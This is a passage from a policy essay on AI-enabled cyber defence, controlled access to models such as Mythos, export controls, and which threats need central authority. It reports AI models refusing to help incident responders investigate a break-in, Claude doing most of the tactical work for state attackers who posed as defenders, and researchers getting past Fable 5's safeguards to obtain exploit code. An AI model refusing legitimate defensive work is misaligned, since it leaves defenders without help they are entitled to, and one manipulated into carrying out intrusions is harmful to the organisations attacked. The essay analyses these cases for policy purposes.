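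Anthropic said the number of repairs was also low because most of the reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code did much better, repairing over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could assign their own staff to repairs, while open-source projects often had to wait for volunteers.

The backlog had grown by the autumn. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities of all severities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew that 629, or about 12 per cent, had been fixed. Even if maintainers had made all those fixes since April, their rate would be about 90 a month, and the remaining 4,458 would take over four years. Some of those flaws are minor, some fixes are missing from the count, and AI may speed up the work. But Anthropic expected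 many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months of June, and maintainers would need to work several times faster to finish by then.

The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's earlier figures and found that maintainers had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. It also calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10 per cent of its findings to maintainers. The 18 cases show that others can find some of the same flaws independently, which is a reason to report them quickly.

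Anthropic has a long list of unreported flaws in widely used software. Anyone who stole the list could attack systems without a model as capable as Mythos. For many of the flaws, the company has published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. When it later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to check that Anthropic has not changed the text. The hashes help outsiders verify what the company knew, but they do not stop insiders from misusing the list.

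### Choosing the defenders

European authorities had little part in the first months of Glasswing. Politico surveyed eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test Mythos Preview, though Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and published its findings.

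The article attributes much of the difference to technical capacity. The British institute had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and a record of testing models before release. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and slow hiring had left important posts empty. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so the main explanation does not seem to be that the company was unwilling to cooperate with Europe. However, if early access depends on having a strong testing institute, the countries that get it may already be better defended than those without one.

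OpenAI presented its own programme as more open. In April it offered vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices, versions of its models with fewer restrictions. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told Gold (2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*) that access should not be limited to "the Fortune 50", America's largest companies. She also said OpenAI did not think it alone should decide who gets its tools.

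By September about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the programme's first tier offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive tasks, and its second offers specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI promised $1 billion in credit for its own products over six months to organisations such as water companies, local governments and small banks. The credit may help those that could not otherwise afford the models, but it also encourages them to build their security around one supplier.

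Vetting matters because attackers can pretend to be defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers passed their requests off as defensive tests, and Claude could not identify who was making them from the requests alone. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

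Vetting reduces this risk but cannot remove it, and the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of letting an attacker use its access, perhaps through a stolen password or a corrupt employee. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200, 86 per cent with 2,000 and practically 100 per cent with hundreds of thousands.

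A supplier can accept such failures if it notices the misuse quickly and closes the account. Wide access therefore depends on the supplier being able to watch its users and cut them off. Anthropic, for example, requires customers of its public model Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A government can also use this power over users to cut off a whole country.

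### Government reviews

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the White House issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The order set up a process for reviewing the most capable models before release and a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software flaws.

Reports differ on whether companies can refuse the 30 days of government access the order provides for. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls the reviews "nominally voluntary". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, feared they could become compulsory in practice. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Ball's argument that secret testing makes this more likely, and that a civilian agency should do most of the testing in the open.

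Later that month the government asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve customers one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). This was formally a request, but the government had already shown that it could do more than ask, and a company that expected an export ban if it refused would have had little choice.

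### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

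The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the code. If so, the ban did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. Officials may also have feared that someone would soon find a more serious way round the safeguards.

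About 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to the older Mythos Preview before the withdrawal. Some kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Constantin observes that continued access depended on the terms of the export rule rather than on how much good each organisation could do with the model.

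Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in Anthropic's words (quoted in Fortune, 2026), use Mythos 5 again. The department also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. It lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

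Anthropic trained a new filter to end the dispute. It blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's role in reviewing new models was still unsettled after the ban ended.

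### Depending on another country

Before June 2026, American export controls covered AI chips and, briefly on paper, the transfer of model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers regarded the June order as the first time such controls were enforced against the use of a running model. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy.

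Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the power of countries at the centre of financial and communications networks. According to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, such a country can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through the network, which they call the panopticon effect. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect. Monitoring is also possible, since a hosted AI model may process a foreign ministry's code and the details of its weaknesses.

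Allies cannot easily rely on assurances that they will keep their access. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. An EU action plan published on 7 July also warned about dependence on systems "that others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

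An AI equivalent of Galileo would be much harder for Europe to build. Two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and the cost of training the best ones has at least doubled each year. Sevenard and Cook add that Europe has expensive energy and struggles to keep its best researchers, and they doubt that regulation can make up for either.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures, such as negotiating guarantees of access, sharing computing facilities with neighbouring countries, and running open-weight models on a government's own machines. They also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A country can fix those without the best AI, so dependence on foreign models is more a growing problem than an immediate emergency.

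### When the models refuse

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's responders investigate, so the responders used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

People investigating a computer break-in often have to show a model the attacker's commands and ask what the malicious code does. These requests can look much like preparation for an attack, so a strict automatic filter tends to block defenders when they most need help, unless the supplier already knows who they are.

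In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, advises companies to get approval to use its models for investigations, and to practise with them, before an attack. This should help large organisations with security teams, but a small hospital that has never heard of the programme may apply only after an intruder has shut down its computers.

The Chinese model was useful because nobody could withdraw it or refuse permission to use it, but attackers have the same advantage. Open-weight models therefore partly protect defenders against a supplier's mistakes or a government's export policy, but they also shorten the head start that differential access is supposed to provide.

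### How long a head start lasts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
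| Gaining the ability to run any code through 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest models |

The closed models were still far ahead at exploiting flaws in a well-tested browser engine. Defenders using them to repair that kind of software had kept most of their advantage after 100 days. The gap was smaller for the company network, which was weakly defended and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours to breach.

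An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt by Kimi K3 had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, roughly what the strongest closed models achieved in a single attempt. In a different simulation, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt with the best public models of early 2026 cost about £65, so ten would cost about £650.

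This calculation is rough, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Repeated attempts may also all fail for the same reason, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tended to be easy to detect. But an attacker looking for any vulnerable company, rather than a particular one, can move on to the next after a failure.

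The evaluators turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker without privileged access must choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that cooperates. The weaker one may be more useful, so the practical head start could be shorter than the gap in ability suggests.

Estimates of that gap vary. In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would match Mythos Preview in six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In August, Brockman thought the cyber capabilities of open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier. Attackers may not need to catch up completely. Baker told Help Net Security that even mid-tier models could give malicious groups a meaningful advantage.

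Defenders can renew their head start when a better model appears. By October, Anthropic was offering approved security teams Mythos 5.1, so an attacker who had caught up with the April preview would still have been behind them. This helps with flaws that only the newest models can find, but not with the thousands Anthropic has already found and maintainers have yet to repair, because attackers may later be able to find those with a weaker model.

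### Who controls access

Critics of Glasswing objected early on that Anthropic was making decisions that belonged to the public. Yoshua Bengio told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who helped shape the EU's code of practice, called for rules on disclosure and oversight.

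Anthropic partly agreed. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run the work, but six months later it was still running the access programme itself.

The June withdrawal makes it harder to argue that governments should simply take over from companies. A government has more right than a company to decide who may use a dangerous technology, but this one acted without published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would have required officials to explain which test Fable 5 had failed and allowed Anthropic to challenge their evidence. That might have taken days, and an emergency could require a faster decision, but the law could allow emergency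 bans that expire unless officials justify them.

Woodward and Rogoyski raise another doubt about leaving the decision to companies. AI developers need enormous investment, and dramatic warnings about their own models can help attract it. The British tests partly address this doubt, because an outside body found that Mythos Preview was a significant advance on earlier models, but the testers could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

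Glasswing can spread power through lasting repairs, but it can also concentrate power in whoever controls access to Mythos. Once Mozilla has repaired Firefox, anyone can install the repaired version, and Anthropic cannot take it back. The June order did not undo Mozilla's earlier fixes to 271 flaws. But programmers keep writing new code, and a company that relies on Mythos to check it needs continued access to the model. Exclusive access is also one of the three conditions that Forethought thinks could make a coup easier. A programme that mainly produced repairs and openly available tools would create less dependence than one that sold a permanent monitoring service.

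The gain in safety is harder to measure than the number of repairs. Nobody has published a count of attacks that Glasswing prevented, and a repair prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used the flaw. In the open-source projects Anthropic reported on, maintainers were known to have fixed about one in eight of the known flaws. If attackers were equally likely to find any of them, Glasswing would have removed about an eighth of the danger from those flaws. The share could be higher if maintainers fixed the worst flaws first, or lower if many users never installed the repairs.

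A fair test would compare Glasswing with what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, or had kept it entirely to itself. Wider release might have brought in thousands more people to write fixes, but it would also have given attackers the model before Mozilla had finished its work. One programme cannot show which effect would have been larger, especially because OpenAI and others were expanding their own programmes at the same time.

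This single case shows that a government can withdraw the strongest defensive AI from foreign users in an afternoon, but not how often this will happen or how much damage a longer interruption would do. Customers had access to other Claude models throughout the 18 days, and some defenders still had Mythos Preview. A hospital or ministry that depended on a single model for its security, with no older version or open-weight alternative ready, would be at much greater risk from an interruption.

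## Which threats can be stopped without a central authority

Distributed defence works best when people can protect themselves without everyone else's cooperation. One way to test a defence is to suppose that one party in a hundred, which might be a computer user, a factory or a country depending on the threat, takes no part in it. If only that party suffers, nobody needs the power to compel it, but if an attacker can use the gap to harm everyone, somebody has to close it.

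### The cost race

In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix Choussat gives a general reason to expect distributed defence to fail. Defenders have to guard against every kind of attack, while attackers can concentrate on one that the defenders have neglected or cannot stop. The United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on intercepting nuclear missiles, and an enemy could respond by building more missiles or faster ones, or by sending a bomb in a shipping container to a dock near Washington.

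Suppose an intruder can enter a company's network by ten routes, and the company can close each one for $2 million. An attack costs the intruder $1 million through an open route and $30 million through a closed one. The company can also pay $6 million for a general measure that closes eight of the routes at once.

| Routes | What the company does | Company spends | Cheapest attack | Company's spending ÷ cheapest attack |
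|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Closes nine separately | $18 million | $1 million | 18 |
| 10 | Closes all ten separately | $20 million | $30 million | 0.67 |
| 10 | Takes the general measure and closes the other two | $10 million | $30 million | 0.33 |
| 20 | Closes all twenty separately | $40 million | $30 million | 1.33 |
| 20 | Takes the general measure and closes the other four | $14 million | $30 million | 0.47 |

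The last column is Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure of the offence–defence balance, in which a higher number means an easier attack. Closing nine routes gives no protection against an attacker who knows about the tenth. The last $2 million of defence spending raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $1 million to $30 million.

In this example, spending on defence grows only in proportion to the number of routes, whereas Choussat claims that it has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply. It would grow exponentially if the defender needed a separate plan for every combination of attacks, since ten threats can occur in more than 1,000 combinations. Choussat gives the example of two pandemics released at once. To prepare for that, a health service would need enough masks, filters and vaccine factories to cope with two pandemics, but not a separate plan for every pair of viruses.

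General measures change the result because they also work against attack routes that nobody has thought of. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects, mainly to find code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, contained 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default, yet anyone who connected could reach some of it without logging in. After Anthropic reported this and other findings, OpenSSH's developers put about 20 per cent of the program's code out of reach of people who haven't logged in. Those people can no longer directly attack any flaw in that code, including flaws that nobody has found.

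One mistake in a general measure could reopen many routes at once. Separate measures for each route cost more than a single general one, but they are less likely to all fail at the same time.

### How the balance changes with investment

The table also illustrates why Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later. While the defender has only enough resources to cover some routes, the attacker can use extra resources to concentrate more force on the uncovered routes. The attacker loses this advantage once the defender covers every route.

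Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as an example. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the fortifications along the Belgian border, probably in significant part because of the cost. Germany's invasion plan exploited the gap. The two researchers think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

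They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a route can stop nearly every attack on it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a route where it greatly outmatches the defender.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds on at least one route, and fails if it fails on all of them.

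Covering every route is the hardest condition to meet. It seems achievable for a program whose code no longer changes, but much less so for a city that must intercept thousands of missiles.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders also do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, because defenders can then repair the ones attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might make both sides more likely to find the same flaws. If so, giving everyone the same AI could help defenders even though attackers would use it too, as long as someone made the repairs.

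### Software attacks

A program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws. Each proper repair removes one permanently, and copying the repair takes almost no effort, so one programmer's work can protect millions of people.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the typesetting program TeX as an example of software that is now nearly free of bugs. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. Most companies keep adding features because they have a direct financial reason to. A security flaw doesn't harm the developer until someone exploits it, and even then the harm often falls on other people.

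The number of flaws in a program can depend as much on how fast new features add them as on how fast maintainers fix them. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, and each month its maintainers find and fix half of those that remain. If nobody adds any code, fewer than one flaw is left on average after seven months. If new features introduce ten more flaws a month, the number settles between 10 and 20. The essay predicts that AI will help, because developers would not have to choose between features and repairs if writing code cost almost nothing.

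Repairs also have to reach the machines that need them. The essay calls the tedious work of installing updates and choosing safe settings the "schlep factor". It says many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to do this work. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited that May, but the worm still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

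The essay predicts that AI agents will install updates and watch for intruders around the clock, even for small organisations. It concludes that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in computer security, though attackers may adopt it sooner. The author has ties to OpenAI, which sells such agents, but wrote in a personal capacity.

Checking and repairing flaws is still slow, however. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed even the 629 known repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. False reports also take up time that maintainers could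 spend on real repairs. According to the same article, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic, and 19 of the first 34 he examined were not vulnerabilities.

If 99 computer owners in a hundred install a security update and one never does, only that owner's computer stays exposed to the flaw. Intruders may use it to attack the other computers, but they would need another way into them. A maintainer who refuses to fix a widely used library does more harm, because everyone who relies on the library stays vulnerable. If the library is open source, someone else can copy the code and fix it. Users of closed software have to wait for its owner, so a law requiring suppliers to fix known flaws could help without giving the government access to anyone's computer.

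The essay also suggests that organisations with very different systems might come to rely on a common AI layer that a single update could protect. This would reduce the schlep factor, but whoever controlled the updates might gain access to all of those systems. The defence could therefore become centralised for convenience, even though it does not technically need a central authority.

### Machine-checked proofs

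A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, so nobody has to find them one by one. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that they had used Claude to prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries would not crash or misuse memory under specified conditions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Fuzzing can find flaws but cannot show that none remain, because nobody can try every input.

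EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method and its limits:

1. Anthropic took 239 existing fuzz tests and turned the result each should have into a mathematical statement about the compiled program.
2. Claude wrote a proof that the statement held for every input under 64 megabytes.
3. The core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked that the proof established the statement.

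The work took a few weeks. Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

People can trust one of these proofs without trusting Claude, because the checker would reject a false step whoever had written it. Anthropic has published some of the proofs and invited others to verify them. This suits distributed defence, since anyone with a copy of a proof can check it without access to the model that wrote it.

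But the guarantees are narrow. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor. Real hardware can behave in ways the model leaves out. A login page that accepted any password could also pass this kind of proof, because a program can be insecure without crashing.

To rule out such errors, someone has to write down exactly what the program should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it. Many programs have no published standard to check them against, but zlib, a method of compressing data, has one. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows that standard.

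AI may be able to work out some of the rules a program should follow without being told them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks such a rule. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it reviewed the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rule.

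Some of the bugs may have been in the models' training data. However, Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them without being shown the code. This means the models are not just remembering the answers, but they still miss errors that matter. Researchers using the same method on current software found new flaws in macOS, the Linux kernel and the compiler for Rust, a programming language that many developers choose for its safety.

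### Engineered disease

Programmers can distribute a software fix worldwide in hours, but people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one person at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. If each infected person infects three others five days later, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections on day 50 and 14 million on day 75. By day 100, the virus would be running out of people to infect.

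This difference in speed is the main reason to think attackers currently have the advantage. Making a dangerous pathogen may also be getting easier. In 2017 Canadian scientists revealed they had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

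Computer attacks happen every day, but biological attacks are very rare. The Windows on Theory essay attributes this rarity partly to the physical obstacles to getting materials, making a weapon and spreading it without being caught. The essay is less clear about the balance between attack and defence in biology than in computer security. The evidence that attackers have the advantage is therefore stronger for released pathogens than for the work of making them.

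Air filters make up for some of the difference in speed. If they halved transmission in the example above, the round of infections after 100 days would number about 3,300 instead of billions, leaving much more time to make a vaccine. Filters also trap airborne particles without anyone having to identify the virus they carry. They would not help against a disease that spread through food or mosquitoes.

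Building owners can install air filters without learning anything about the people inside. Suppose filters everywhere reduced the number of people each case infects from 3 to 0.9, so that outbreaks died out. If owners refused to install them in buildings that had accounted for 1 per cent of transmission, that number would rise only to 0.92, and outbreaks would still shrink. A government might subsidise filters or require them in new buildings, but it would not need every owner to install them.

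Early detection needs more coordination because laboratories have to share their results. They can test sewage for a virus's genetic material, which shows that the virus has reached a district but not who has it. If one town in a hundred doesn't test, the rest of the system still works, but an outbreak that begins there may go unnoticed until it reaches a neighbouring town. With the virus above, each five-day delay would triple the number of new infections.

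Effective screening of DNA orders, by contrast, depends on an authority, or an agreement among governments, that can reach every supplier. A company that makes DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is, so it has to see what every customer is making. If one company in a hundred doesn't screen, an attacker who knows which one can order from it, and the checks at the other 99 achieve very little.

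That authority could still be much narrower than the one Bostrom describes. It would regulate companies that sell a specialised product and would have no reason to watch the general public. It would become more intrusive if laboratories could make the DNA themselves with cheap machines, because officials would have to inspect the laboratories or require manufacturers to build screening into every machine.

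Some organisms might defeat most of these defences. Choussat argues that outbreak monitoring and plans for antibiotics would break down against mirror life. Filters could trap mirror bacteria in the air, but not in soil or water. The main hope is to stop anyone from making such an organism, which again requires every capable laboratory to cooperate.

### Dangerous AI training

People can protect themselves from some uses of a dangerous AI system by patching their software or filtering their air. But these precautions do not stop anyone from building the system, and once copies are widespread, nobody can reliably recall them. Preventing its creation requires finding out about the training in time.

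For now, training the most capable models takes equipment that is hard to hide. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a training run on 100,000 specialised chips would need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the data centre, the power company knows how much electricity it uses, and the chip manufacturer knows who bought the hardware. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could begin by recording where those chips go.

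The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so inspectors who found a data centre would still need records from its machines, or access to the site, to tell which it was doing. They could check this without reading the public's messages, but they would learn a lot about the companies' research.

Tracking chips requires close to worldwide participation, at least among countries that have the hardware, because even small gaps could let someone train a dangerous system. If the world had ten million advanced chips and 1 per cent of them escaped the register, somebody could have the 100,000 needed for a training run. A single country that refused inspections could also do a training run if it had a large enough data centre. Voluntary restraint by everyone else might delay a dangerous system, but it would also make a lead more valuable to whoever ignored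 the agreement.

It may also work only for a while if, as Choussat expects, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for training. If that number fell by two-thirds each year, a run that took 100,000 chips would take about 1,200 after four years, which would fit in a warehouse and use less than two megawatts. After another two years it would take fewer than 140. Buterin's hardware pause has the same limitation.

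The Windows on Theory essay proposes living with some proliferation by ensuring that "good actors" have far more computing power than bad ones. If intelligence increases with computing power, the good actors may be able to predict attacks and find defences that the attackers haven't thought of. This could work against a small group with a modest model, but not against a weapon that nobody could block. Someone would also have to decide who counted as a good actor and keep the others from catching up, which would require much of the authority that the proposal might seem to avoid.

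### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of missile defence in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here E[S] is the expected number of missiles that hit the target, A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q is the chance that an unintercepted missile hits the target. Suppose Q is 1, P is 0.9 and the defender has one interceptor for each missile. Then, on average, 1 missile hits the target in an attack of 10, 10 in an attack of 100, and 100 in an attack of 1,000. The target suffers more damage as the attack grows, even though the defender adds interceptors in the same proportion.

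Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could protect itself by filling the sky with interceptors, even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. If so, adding missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. They find it more plausible that drones could fill the air around a target, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several opponents in turn, but they consider this far from certain. They also expect growing swarms to help attackers at first.

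Even a nuclear shield that worked well would have another problem, because it would make striking first less risky for the country that owned it. Suppose two rivals have 100 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If its rival fired all 100, about ten would get through, which is enough to make war a terrible idea. But if the country with the shield struck first and destroyed 90 of its rival's warheads on the ground, only ten would be left for retaliation. On average one would get through, and there would be a 35 per cent chance that none did.

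Even if a country builds a missile shield purely for protection, the shield looks to its rival like preparation for a first strike, because the country now seems able to survive the retaliation. The rival would need 1,000 warheads instead of 100 to be sure of getting about ten through after a first strike. It might also keep its missiles ready to launch at a few minutes' notice, which would make an accidental war more likely. Better AI for tracking and intercepting missiles could have the same effect if only one side had it.

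Rival states can sometimes limit a threat by treaty, without a world government. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences, and each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. It depended on having only two main parties and on installations large enough for satellites to see. A similar agreement to limit the software that guides interceptors would be much harder to verify.

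Within a country, a missile shield has to be centralised, because radars and launchers in different places must respond together within minutes. Its operators need to track objects in the sky, which doesn't require monitoring citizens at home. If one town in a hundred stays outside the shield, the others can still be protected. Imperfect interception is a more serious problem, since a shield that stops 99 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads still lets ten through.

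Defence against small drones can be more local. A power station can put up nets or keep its own interceptor drones, and neither would threaten another country's nuclear deterrent. An attacker could still choose an undefended power station, so local protection reduces the danger to the protected site more than the danger to the country. Jamming a drone's radio signals requires rules, because a jammer can also disrupt nearby aircraft and telephones.

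### How much authority each defence needs

The table lists defences in order of how much central authority they need, from least to most. DNA screening and the tracking of AI chips are near the bottom because one gap could defeat them. But they need not involve watching ordinary people while a few companies control the necessary equipment. If that equipment became cheap and common, the authority would have to watch many more people or accept that some would evade it.

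| Threat and defence | Who runs the defence | What they have to see | If one party in a hundred takes no part | Central authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks: repairs and proofs | Programmers and computer owners | The code | Machines without the repair stay exposed | Little; perhaps a duty on suppliers to fix known flaws |
| Disease: air filters | Building owners | Nothing about individuals | Transmission rises slightly | Little; perhaps subsidies or building rules |
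| Disease: early detection | Laboratories and health services | Traces of pathogens in each district | Some outbreaks come to light later | Some, to coordinate testing and share results |
| Small drones: local defences | Owners of likely targets | The air around each site | Attackers can choose an unprotected site | Some, to regulate jammers and interceptors |
| Missiles: a national shield | The armed forces | Missiles and aircraft over a wide area | Uncovered places stay exposed | A central command in each country, and agreements between rivals |
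| Disease: DNA screening | Every company that makes DNA | Orders and customers' identities | Attackers can use the company that does not screen | Strong authority over a small industry, in every country that has one |
| Dangerous AI training: tracking hardware | Governments, with chip makers and data centres | Chip sales, large sites and some records of their use | The missing hardware may be enough to train a dangerous system | Strong authority over large computing centres, close to worldwide |

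## Whether surveillance can protect people without controlling them

DNA screening and chip tracking involve watching a few companies. To stop attackers who need no special equipment, a government would have to watch the public, and almost everyone it watched would be innocent. Such a system may miss the few attackers, and it gives the government power over everyone else.

### Looking for one person in a million

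Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are plotting an attack. A detector that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. It would classify about 99.9 per cent of the population correctly, but only about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be a plotter. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how rare plotters are.

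A flag still raises the chance that someone is a plotter from one in a million to about one in a thousand. But investigators then have to check 100,000 people. At ten hours each, that would occupy about 600 investigators for a year, and ten hours is little time to rule out a secret plan.

Better AI could help a great deal by making fewer false accusations. The table keeps the detection rate at 99 per cent.

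| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 50% |

By comparison, raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more plotter.

AI could also test everyone on the list again. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 98 plotters and only 100 innocent people on the list. But the mistakes would probably be related. A historian of terrorism reads many of the same pages as a terrorist and may telephone some of the same people, so her browsing and her phone records would both make her look suspicious. To clear her, the second test might have to include her messages, which would make it more intrusive than the first.

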